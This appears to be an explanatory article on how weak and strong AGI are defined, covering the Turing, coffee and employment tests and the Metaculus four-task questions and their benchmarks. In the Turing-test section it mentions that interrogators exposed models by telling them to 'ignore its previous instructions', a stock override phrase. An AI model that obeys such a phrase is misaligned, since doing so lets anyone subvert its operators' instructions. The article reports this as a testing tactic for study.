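# Benchmarks and intermediate milestones for defining weak and strong AGI

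## What "AGI" means and why it has been split into grades

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at about human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Researchers roughly agree on this definition but disagree about how much a system must do to qualify, and many now speak of grades of AGI instead of a single threshold. Weak AGI meets a low standard of generality, such as doing several unrelated tasks that an ordinary educated person can do. Strong AGI meets a high one, such as matching skilled humans across nearly all mental tasks and, in some versions, physical ones. Superintelligence ranks above both and means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

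### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could upset the military balance between great powers. Gubrud defined advanced AGI as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and ...", able to reason with general knowledge and to replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Hardly anyone noticed this demanding standard for some years.

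Others later came up with the term independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. He thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for other ideas. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less. A few years later, Gubrud joined an online discussion and pointed to the 1997 paper. Legg recalls in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that the group responded by asking, more or less, who he was.

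Goertzel's circle wanted a word for the goal that most AI research had given up on. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) illustrated the gap between that goal and existing AI with two IBM systems. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not work on any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy but would also have needed reprogramming to do insurance or call-centre work. They compared this to a person needing brain surgery for each new kind of task.

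In much ordinary use, "AGI" has since come to mean something more demanding. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who finds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or are really asking about consciousness. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, treats AGI and superintelligence as synonyms. *AGI*, by the AI evaluator METR, makes a smaller shift. It gives the common definition, matching or exceeding humans on the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and then adopts a stricter one, under which an AI must be able to take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert would, and handle complicated projects that last for months.

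Others set a low bar. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Someone using METR's bar could accept every fact in that argument and still conclude that AGI had not arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that when leading figures at OpenAI and Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had come, neither named a definition or a test.

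### How many tasks, how well, and compared with whom

A definition of AGI has to specify how many kinds of task the system must do (its generality), how well it must do them (its performance), and which humans to compare it with. Generality and performance vary separately. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but can't do anything else. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet users could ask them about almost anything. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* makes the same comparison between the chess computer Deep Blue, which was narrow and strong, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that was general and weak.

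Both scales are continuous, so where a system becomes "general enough" is a matter of choice. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is an arbitrary point. Todd concedes that any line is arbitrary but thinks there is a good reason to draw it at the human level. An AI with a narrower range than a person's remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that could do nearly everything a person does would act more like an addition to the workforce, and the economic consequences could be of a different order. That argument supports a high bar for AGI.

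The choice of humans to compare against matters just as much. Systems that win gold at the mathematics Olympiad beat almost anyone picked at random, but Todd objects that employers hire specialists, not random people. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI accordingly compare AI with skilled adults. Tools and time also matter, because a mathematician with good software can do far more than the same mathematician with a pencil. The human baseline is the group of people, and their score, that testers compare an AI's result with, so a result "above human level" means little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

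Some researchers would also require efficient learning. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet and should learn better than people do from much less reading. By that standard, a system could match people at every task on a list and still not qualify.

### The older tests

Earlier proposals mostly avoided these choices by naming one task or kind of achievement and treating success at it as the sign of general intelligence.

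The best-known test is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. It adapts a party game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman to work out which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. People often quote a pass mark of five minutes and 70%, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that those figures come from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Later versions vary widely in difficulty. To win the top Loebner Prize, a program would have had to fool half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation while also interpreting sound and pictures, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013). In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine.

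The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted in 2007 that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a procedure. The robot knocks at the door, explains itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robotics, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes the coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old with a week's practice could do this in the vast majority of homes.

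Goertzel's robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test, which requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. His sample list, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes receptionist, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to call this far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of these jobs, so human-level AI could hardly mean anything else. He also suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. This makes the test a scale as well as a threshold, and in this respect it is the closest of the older tests to the graded schemes that came later.

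### Why one threshold became less useful

Single tests had misled people before. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 I. J. Good still wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. When programs reached that strength, they could only play chess. MIRI draws the same lesson from Google's self-driving car, which relied on what MIRI calls "cheats", such as precise maps of almost every road it would use. In both cases engineers achieved the result without the general ability people had expected it to require.

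Language models raised a different difficulty, because they are general and have passed some of the tests, while machines still struggle with others. MIRI had arranged the four tests in what looked like rising order of difficulty, with conversation first and coffee second. Machines did pass the conversation test first. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. A model also passed in Finland, where researchers had expected the local language and culture to give it away. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in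 three.

These conversations are short, the Finnish sample is small, and the results depend a good deal on the instructions given to the model. In an online game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, people facing a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time, which is better than guessing. So the results settle whether a model can pass Turing's test in its brief, casual form, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do in half an hour with a judge who knows what to ask.

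Making coffee has proved harder than MIRI's ordering would suggest. In April 2026 the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its general-purpose model could make coffee about as well as its own specialist systems. But according to Business Ghana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, the model could not yet carry out a complex chore from one instruction. It would fail if simply asked to make toast, but tended to succeed if someone talked it through each step. Robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar houses, the other half of Wozniak's challenge. Apple trained a system in 1,000 virtual homes, and a robot using it reached a 91% success rate in real homes new to it, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026). Still, experts told CBS News, in *Are humanoid robots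 ready to scrub your kitchen*, that wide adoption of home robots was years off.

The gap can appear within a single model. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as scenes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so these rates do not carry over to real homes.

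AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern researchers call uneven abilities. This undermines a single threshold for AGI, because such a test relies on inferring ability at other tasks from performance on the ones tested. A person who can talk sensibly about any subject can almost certainly learn to use an unfamiliar coffee machine, so a conversation gives an examiner some evidence that the person could do so. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that this inference fails for machines because the designers of human tests assume that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Without that assumption, a pass is evidence of ability only at the task tested and perhaps a few similar ones.

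One response is to use more tasks and more than one threshold. The forecasting site Metaculus did this with separate four-task questions for weak and strong AGI. Others have replaced the threshold with levels or a profile of scores.

### Not the same as Searle's weak and strong AI

The words "weak" and "strong" already had another use in the philosophy of mind. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle distinguished two views. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle argued against strong AI with the Chinese room thought experiment, which depends on the premise that handling symbols according to rules is not enough to understand what they mean (Internet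 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Chinese Room Argument*).

Weak and strong AGI are grades of ability and leave open whether a machine understands anything. A machine that could do every job on Nilsson's list would count as strong AGI even if a follower of Searle denied that it understood anything. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that advanced AGI would not have to be conscious. The two sets of terms were confused partly because the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the phrase because of Searle's use of it, and also because its opposite would have meant calling Deep Blue "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to its makers given how well it played chess.

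### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A milestone is a stated capability that marks progress towards a larger goal and whose arrival can be dated. Adams and colleagues tried to map milestones all the way to AGI, with Nilsson's standard as the final goal. Because human intelligence is so varied, they thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure was practically impossible, so they arranged scenarios by stages of child development. In these scenarios, an AI might learn in a preschool, work through a school reading curriculum, join a high-school class or take Wozniak's coffee test.

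They also saw that a list of tasks could fail as a test, because engineers might write a separate specialist program for each task and add a switch to choose between them. MIRI imagined a similar patchwork, a "Kludge AI", that would be superhuman at a few things, terrible at most, and possibly unable to apply what it learned in one area to another. Some people who set tests therefore insist on a unified system, meaning a single integrated system that does all the listed tasks.

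Forecasters have to be stricter about wording than most researchers, because someone must eventually declare the answer. They write resolution criteria, which are rules for how and when to settle a question. A question can resolve "yes" for something few people would recognise as AGI if its criteria are too loose, or stay open over a detail if they are too tight.

Benchmark scores also need careful interpretation. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Saturation may reflect the limits of the benchmark more than the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests on learning unfamiliar tasks, cautions that saturation of its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would not prove AGI. The harness, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and input format during a test, can matter even more. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026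 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Which figure to use depends on whether the goal is to grade models under identical conditions or to find out what a model can do with software that suits it.

Some evaluators measure a time horizon instead of setting a pass mark. The time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI completes tasks of that length at a given success rate.

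## The four-task definition of weak AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. It combines the forecasts into a community prediction and scores the forecasters for accuracy. Its question on weak AGI, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. Forecasters estimate when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced a single AI system that can do all of the following:

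- pass a Turing test as demanding as the one set for the Loebner Silver Prize, and do so reliably;
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
- score at the 75th percentile of human candidates on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the exam pages;
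- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The question describes the four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. That understates the difficulty of the SAT task, which requires a 75th-percentile score that about three-quarters of test takers don't reach. But the list is much less demanding than Metaculus's list for strong AGI, which includes physical work by a robot.

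### One system, and who settles disputes

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game. This requirement rules out the collection of specialist programs that worried Adams and colleagues.

The requirement that a single system meet all four criteria also complicates the usual tally of which ones AI has met. According to Blockchain News, on 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four as done. He credited each to a different model (GPT-3 for the Winograd test, GPT-4 for the SAT and GPT-4.5 for the Turing test), leaving only Montezuma's Revenge. A newer model can probably do the written tests at least as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, so the single-system requirement is partly a formality. It matters more for the game, which specialist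 programs had played well for years. On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money prediction market, one trader bet "no" because of the game and the single-system requirement.

When forecasters disagree about the question's wording, Metaculus' administrators say how they interpret it. Their interpretation of the Turing test has had large consequences. Someone also has to build the system and show that it works, so the question would stay open if several companies could build a convincing imitation of a human but none did.

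### The Turing test

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that ended after 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes the format of the 2018 finals, which involved four judges, four chatbots and four people. In each of four rounds, each judge spent 25 minutes questioning one chatbot and one person by instant message, so each chatbot faced 100 minutes of questioning. A chatbot had to fool half the judges to win silver. Mitsuku, which won the bronze prize in 2018, did not come close to doing so.

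With only four judges, luck matters a good deal. If a program imitated a human so well that every judge had to guess, it would have an even chance of fooling each judge and an 11/16 chance, or about 69%, of fooling at least two. It would still miss the prize in nearly a third of contests. The word "reliably" in the Metaculus criterion suggests that one lucky win would not be enough, but the criterion doesn't specify a number of contests or a success rate.

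Metaculus' administrators saw in old Loebner transcripts that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the criterion means "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". They contrasted this with a test whose judges know little or nothing about the field, so a casual chat with a member of the public doesn't count.

The best-known claim of a pass comes from an experiment whose main result appeared in the previous section. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) give the full design and add a longer version of the experiment. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness, competing with an AI to seem human. The 1,023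 games they analysed had a median of eight messages.

Some models were prompted to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others were told only some background on the game and recent news, that they were in a Turing test, and that they should convince the interrogator they were human. In the 15-minute version, 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

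| AI system | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| ELIZA (1960s chatbot) | 18% | 27% | 17% |

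The persona clearly affected the result, but Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine it, because any AI needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. Metaculus's requirement that the system be unified seems compatible with that view, since a prompt changes how one system behaves without adding a second.

The judges are a bigger obstacle. If GPT-5 kept its 59% success rate at the Loebner finals, it would fool at least two of four judges about 81% of the time. But Jones and Bergen used ordinary participants, and they leave expert judges and conversations of an hour or more to future work. Their data are mixed on how experts would do. Participants who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. However, interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the witness to ignore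 its previous instructions. Few tried either, and it isn't clear whether the tactics worked or whether better interrogators chose them. Most games involved small talk, and only 12% included questions testing knowledge or reasoning.

The Finnish test was less like Loebner conditions than its 30-to-100-minute games suggest, because players judged one game while answering questions in another, and the median judge asked only five questions. The choice of question again made a difference. *Cultural Competence in Context* scored each approach by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided ones. Judges who went by known strengths and weaknesses of language models scored 0.29. Those who relied on linguistic cues such as slang scored −0.35, which means they were wrong more often than right. This gives some reason to think informed judges would be harder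 to fool, though the 0.29 score comes from just 24 exchanges.

A determined judge could also exploit the way companies train their chatbots. If the judge asks how to make a chemical weapon, a commercial chatbot may give a stiff lecture on why it can't help, which few people would do. Knowing too much can give a chatbot away too. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would more likely say "no idea" than give the exact figure.

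*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* ranks this as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, and a judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it. In 2023 its author thought that two minutes with an unpractised judge were usually enough to expose a chatbot. The later experiments show that this is no longer true of a well-prompted model. Neither experiment tested whether informed judges could still expose such a model in 25 minutes.

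### The Winograd test

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve without effort. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about trophies, suitcases and how one thing fits inside another.

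Researchers first hoped that a machine would need common sense to answer Winograd schema questions. But programs could answer some of them by exploiting word associations, so the criterion requires a "robust" version of the test, such as WinoGrande, a larger and harder collection.

Mollick's attribution of this milestone to GPT-3 is probably too early, because GPT-3 scored well below 90% on WinoGrande. Few forecasters now treat the criterion as an obstacle. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an early-2025 trial of an OpenAI agent that operates a web browser, described the Winograd and SAT criteria as long since saturated. Because models can now answer Winograd-style questions, Turing test judges can no longer use them to expose chatbots quickly.

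### SAT mathematics

For the SAT, the system has to read the questions, formulas and diagrams from pictures of the pages and solve the problems. In 2016, the 75th percentile was a score of 600 out of 800. Mollick says GPT-4 reached this level, and there is little dispute about the score itself.

Forecasters have argued about the limit on training data. The criterion, as many of them quoted it, allows "less than ten SAT exams" in the training data, plus other mathematics problems if they are arguably distinct. Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, where past SAT papers are easy to find. Developers rarely disclose exactly what they used. Taken literally, the limit could disqualify a model with a perfect score, or make it impossible to show that any model qualifies.

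It is unclear whether the limit still applies, because some quotations of the criterion include it, while another omits it and ends with the requirement to use images. Forecasters still treated the limit as binding in 2024, so if Metaculus dropped it, it probably did so after that.

One forecaster defended the limit on principle, arguing that a system is less general if it needs masses of data to do well. Bach's demand for efficient learning rests on much the same idea. Another forecaster suggested testing models on an SAT written after their training data ended. That would deal with memorised answers, but the question requires an exam from about 2015 to 2020. The change would also be unfair to people who had forecast a late date because they took the limit seriously.

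### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game in which the player explores an underground maze, avoiding traps and collecting keys. It became a standard problem for reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Scientific American, the method works well when a program gets frequent feedback on its moves. The game gives very little feedback, and some of its rewards lead to dead ends. A program pressing buttons at random will almost never complete the long sequence of exact moves needed to make progress.

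Forecasters were predicting when AI would become competent at Montezuma's Revenge before the weak AGI question existed. Anthony (2017) asked this in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?*, and the forecast settled on June 2019. That was not far off, since GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* reported that in 2018 OpenAI announced a program that typically found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally found them all.

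So OpenAI's program had already explored all 24 rooms when the weak AGI question opened. But it was too specialized to take the SAT or hold a conversation, and it needed far more than 100 hours of practice. Later specialized programs improved more slowly than expected. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) collected forecasts of the best score by February 2023 from a program given no special knowledge of the game. The median forecast was about 1.08 million points, but the actual figure was 43,791.

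General models, by contrast, could talk about the game but struggled to see and control it. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes OpenAI's agent playing a much simpler platform game. The agent recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a grappling tool, but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving up. It finished after several hints from the user. The author considered the Metaculus criterion met as originally intended, while accepting that the real game was far beyond the agent's vision and control. That reading is hard to accept because the criterion explicitly requires the system to play from the screen with the standard controls.

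In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug had GPT-6 Astra play the real game, pausing the game while the model reasoned. He doubted whether the run met the question's detailed criteria.

Pausing has become a common way to let slow-thinking models play fast games. Notebookcheck reports that an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had the same model play the 3D puzzle game Portal, which paused whenever Astra needed to think. The model finished the game without a walkthrough in about 3,300 tool calls, and the full recording lasted about 24 hours.

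The Metaculus wording leaves unclear whether a run counts if the game is paused while the model thinks. It allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests counting only time in the game, not the model's thinking time. A paused run could then easily fit within the limit. But a person playing in real time has to judge a jump while an enemy is moving, and pausing removes that difficulty. If "real-time play" describes how the system must play as well as how to count the hours, a paused run fails.

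The word "learn" is also a problem, because a program trained from scratch has to discover where the keys are, while a language model may have been trained on walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, which has been popular since the 1980s. At least some copies of the criterion limit SAT papers in the training data, but the criterion sets no such limit on descriptions of the game.

### The forecast since 2020

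The community's median forecast, the date it considers equally likely to be too early or too late, moved about 25 years earlier between 2020 and 2023, then began to move later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported much of the initial shift in July 2023, and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gives the earliest median date in the table. The later figures come from dated copies of Metaculus' pages.

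| Date of forecast | Median | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 20 | The Decoder |
| About a year before July 2023 | October 2042 | not given | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | not given | Metaculus |
| 24 March 2023 | a little over two years away | not given | Leong |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 747 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 1,591 | Metaculus |
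| September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 1,675 | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 1,700 | Anthony |
| Between mid-May and 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | about 1,800 | Metaculus |

The median forecast date fell most steeply in 2022 and early 2023, as language models improved quickly. In July 2023 the median was January 2026, which passed without the question resolving. During 2025 the median moved at least nine months later in about eight months, even though AI kept becoming more capable.

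When a predicted date passes and the question is still open, people who expected an early "yes" have to change their forecasts, and the median tends to move later. Forecasters may also have started to read the criteria more closely. Several critics suspected that many had been predicting their own idea of AGI without checking whether anyone was likely to stage a Loebner-style contest or certify a training set. A later median can therefore mean that people expect a longer wait for such a contest or certification, and it is poor evidence that they expect slower progress in AI.

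The 2026 figure was about six weeks earlier than the one from October 2025. The community assigned a 50% probability to dates between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. Metaculus still listed the question as open.

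## The four-task definition of strong AGI on Metaculus

Seven months after the weak AGI question opened, the forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote a harder one. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asks when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced a single AI system that can do four things, each of which at least some humans can do. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market on the same question, reproduces an older version of the criteria. The system must be able to:

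- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from a kit of about 2021, or build something equivalent, working on its own from human-readable instructions;
- score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law;
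- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, at the first attempt.

The system must again be unified, able for example to name the parts of the car while it builds it.

Metaculus has since relaxed the third criterion. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy of the page from 26 February 2026, which requires only a 90% average on MMLU. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% on one subject would now meet this criterion, though it would have failed under the older wording.

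### Three ways to resolve the question

The question can resolve without anyone running the four tests. It resolves on whichever of these comes first: a direct demonstration that one system meets all the criteria, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system could meet them, or a decision by majority vote of a committee of Barnett and two AI experts whom Barnett would choose in good faith.

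The resolution date is the day the system and its abilities were first described in public, even if the verdict comes later. If the committee decided in 2028 that a model announced in 2027 had qualified, the answer would be 2027.

These routes avoid one weakness of the easier question, which could stay open because nobody stages a Loebner-style contest. But they depend more on trust, since a developer has an interest in making the claim. Developers would have to vouch for these particular abilities, including assembling the model car, rather than just announce that AGI has arrived.

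The Turing test and the model car assembly task also require only one successful demonstration each. This is hard to reconcile with the word "reliably" in the Turing criterion, and it makes the definition easier to meet than it first appears.

### Knowledge and programming

MMLU no longer separates the leading models. Another Metaculus question about it, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (isinlor, 2020), resolved to 20 June 2025, two months before the date in the community's final forecast.

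The APPS criterion uses "top-1 strict accuracy". "Top-1" means that the model submits only one answer per problem. "Strict" means that a program gets credit only if it passes every test case.

Recent APPS scores are scarce because developers have moved on to harder programming tests. The Metaculus question *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022) closed in September 2025 and was still unresolved in June 2026, although it concerned the benchmark's easiest problems.

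Current models very likely have this ability. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, a task that the evaluators Epoch AI and METR thought would take a person between two and 17 weeks. Interview problems are far smaller. A strict 90% could still be hard to reach if enough of the benchmark's test cases are faulty, but that would reflect a defect in APPS rather than the models' programming ability.

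### The two-hour conversation

Judges in Barnett's Turing test must try to identify the machine by asking interesting and difficult questions chosen to favour the human participants. Nobody appears to have published a two-hour trial of this kind. The successful trials described in earlier sections used only text, with ordinary participants as judges and conversations of five to 15 minutes. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that language models routinely pass such casual tests, but that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

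*Who are you?* reports a recent experiment that made the impersonation harder by having the machine imitate a particular person. Researchers at the University of Illinois built a system that drew on ten years of one author's messages, and asked the author's friends and colleagues to judge it. Judges identified the author in 13 of 20 rounds against the system. When the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, judges chose the system in seven of ten rounds, but neither result differs reliably from guessing.

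Knowing the person should help a judge, but the format removed much of that advantage. Each round lasted at most ten minutes and had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to stop judges from asking about shared memories. Barnett's judges could ask whatever they thought would expose the machine. They would also have time to check whether an answer from an hour earlier still held, and they could ask for a voice message or send a photograph to discuss.

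The short trials make it seem plausible that AI can already pass this test, but finding out would take a properly run contest.

### The model car

The Ferrari 312 T4 was a 1979 Formula One car, and the kit Barnett chose came from the publisher De Agostini. Building the kit means repeatedly finding the right small part, working out from a picture where it goes, and fitting it without damaging the rest, all in the right order. The criterion has no time limit and requires only a satisfactory result.

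The closest current test of a general model is a benchmark from New York University and Nvidia. In *RoboBuilder*, Bhat, Uy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra use a simulated robot arm to build 15 objects, mostly chairs and tables, from drawings marked with dimensions. Each object needed two to nine steps. Astra could see the scene through four cameras and write its own software to measure distances.

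It finished every step in seven of the 15 assemblies, but put every part within 10 mm of its target in only one, a small table. Overall, it completed 31 of 65 steps. In 11 of those 31 steps, the part ended up within 10 mm of its target, in six within 5 mm and in one within 2 mm. Runs took an average of 107 minutes.

The simulation also made the job easier than assembling a real kit. The software supplied the order of assembly and fixed two parts together once they touched properly, so Astra never had to drive a screw. When Bhat and colleagues 3D-printed two of the objects and used a physical robot, Astra could not build one. For the other, the same small table, it placed all the pegs, but not symmetrically or at the right distances from the edges.

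Some of the difficulty comes from long sequences, in which one badly placed part spoils the next step, but even a single part is hard to place precisely. In 280 one-step tasks, Astra with drawings and its own measuring software placed 69% of parts within 10 mm, 16% within 2 mm and 2.5% within 1 mm. An error of 10 mm may leave a chair looking roughly right, but on a model car it could easily be larger than the part.

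Following the manual is a separate obstacle. *JARVIS* (2026) tested nine models on 50 simulated LEGO tasks, with picture instructions and no text. The best overall score was 17.39 out of 100, even with partial credit and a 5 cm tolerance for placing bricks. Three of the leading models averaged about 40 when adding one or two bricks to a small structure, but about 4 when adding six or more to a large one. In a test of planning alone, the best model correctly identified only a quarter of the steps in the manuals. Most of these models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are well behind the frontier of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what newer ones could do.

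Specialized systems do better. *FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) trained a two-armed robot system on expert demonstrations of furniture assembly and raised its average success rate in simulation from 48% to 80% across three types of furniture. *AlphaNIST*, released in October 2026, used trial and error in simulation to teach a robot arm to fit small mechanical parts, some 4 mm across. A separately trained version completed sequences of ten parts.

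These systems suggest that current methods can do the physical handling. But neither system alone would meet Barnett's criteria, because each learned a particular set of assemblies and could not hold a two-hour conversation. A developer might instead have a language model read the manual and pass each movement to a specialized controller. It is unclear whether that would count as unified. The question excludes specialist subsystems "cobbled together" for these tasks, but a controller that could handle many kinds of object might be acceptable.

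Robotics is also improving quickly. Clark describes an Anthropic experiment with a four-legged robot, in which Claude Opus 4.1 could not do any of the tasks by itself in August 2025. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 completed all but one in under ten minutes, and Anthropic attributed the gain to general improvements in its models rather than special effort on robotics. The start-up Sunday reports that its household robot folded clothes with a 99.1% success rate over nearly 800 attempts. Small errors matter less in folding clothes than in assembling a model car, but after a year of progress like this, it is risky to assume that robots will remain unable to do assembly for long.

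Some critics question the model car task because a system that could do all knowledge work but not control a robot would transform the economy, yet fail the definition. Others think the whole list is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could still qualify. The market put the chance that the question is too weak at 76% in April 2026, but too few people had traded for the figure to mean much.

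### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial Turing test

Barnett came to regard the four-task wording as out of date. The replacement, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), drops the car, MMLU and APPS and relies on conversation alone. Barnett considered it a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI. The older wording doesn't say how much the judges should know about AI or what share of them the machine must convince, and leaves Metaculus' administrators to decide whether a test was well designed. The newer question defines each of its terms:

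- **Long** means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- **Informed** means that all the judges, and all the humans competing with the AI, have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails.
- **Adversarial** means that the judges do their best to identify the AI and the human competitors do their best to show that they are human.

The last two conditions make the test much harder than a casual chat. A human competitor who understands language models can deliberately say things a model probably wouldn't, and an expert judge will know what to look for.

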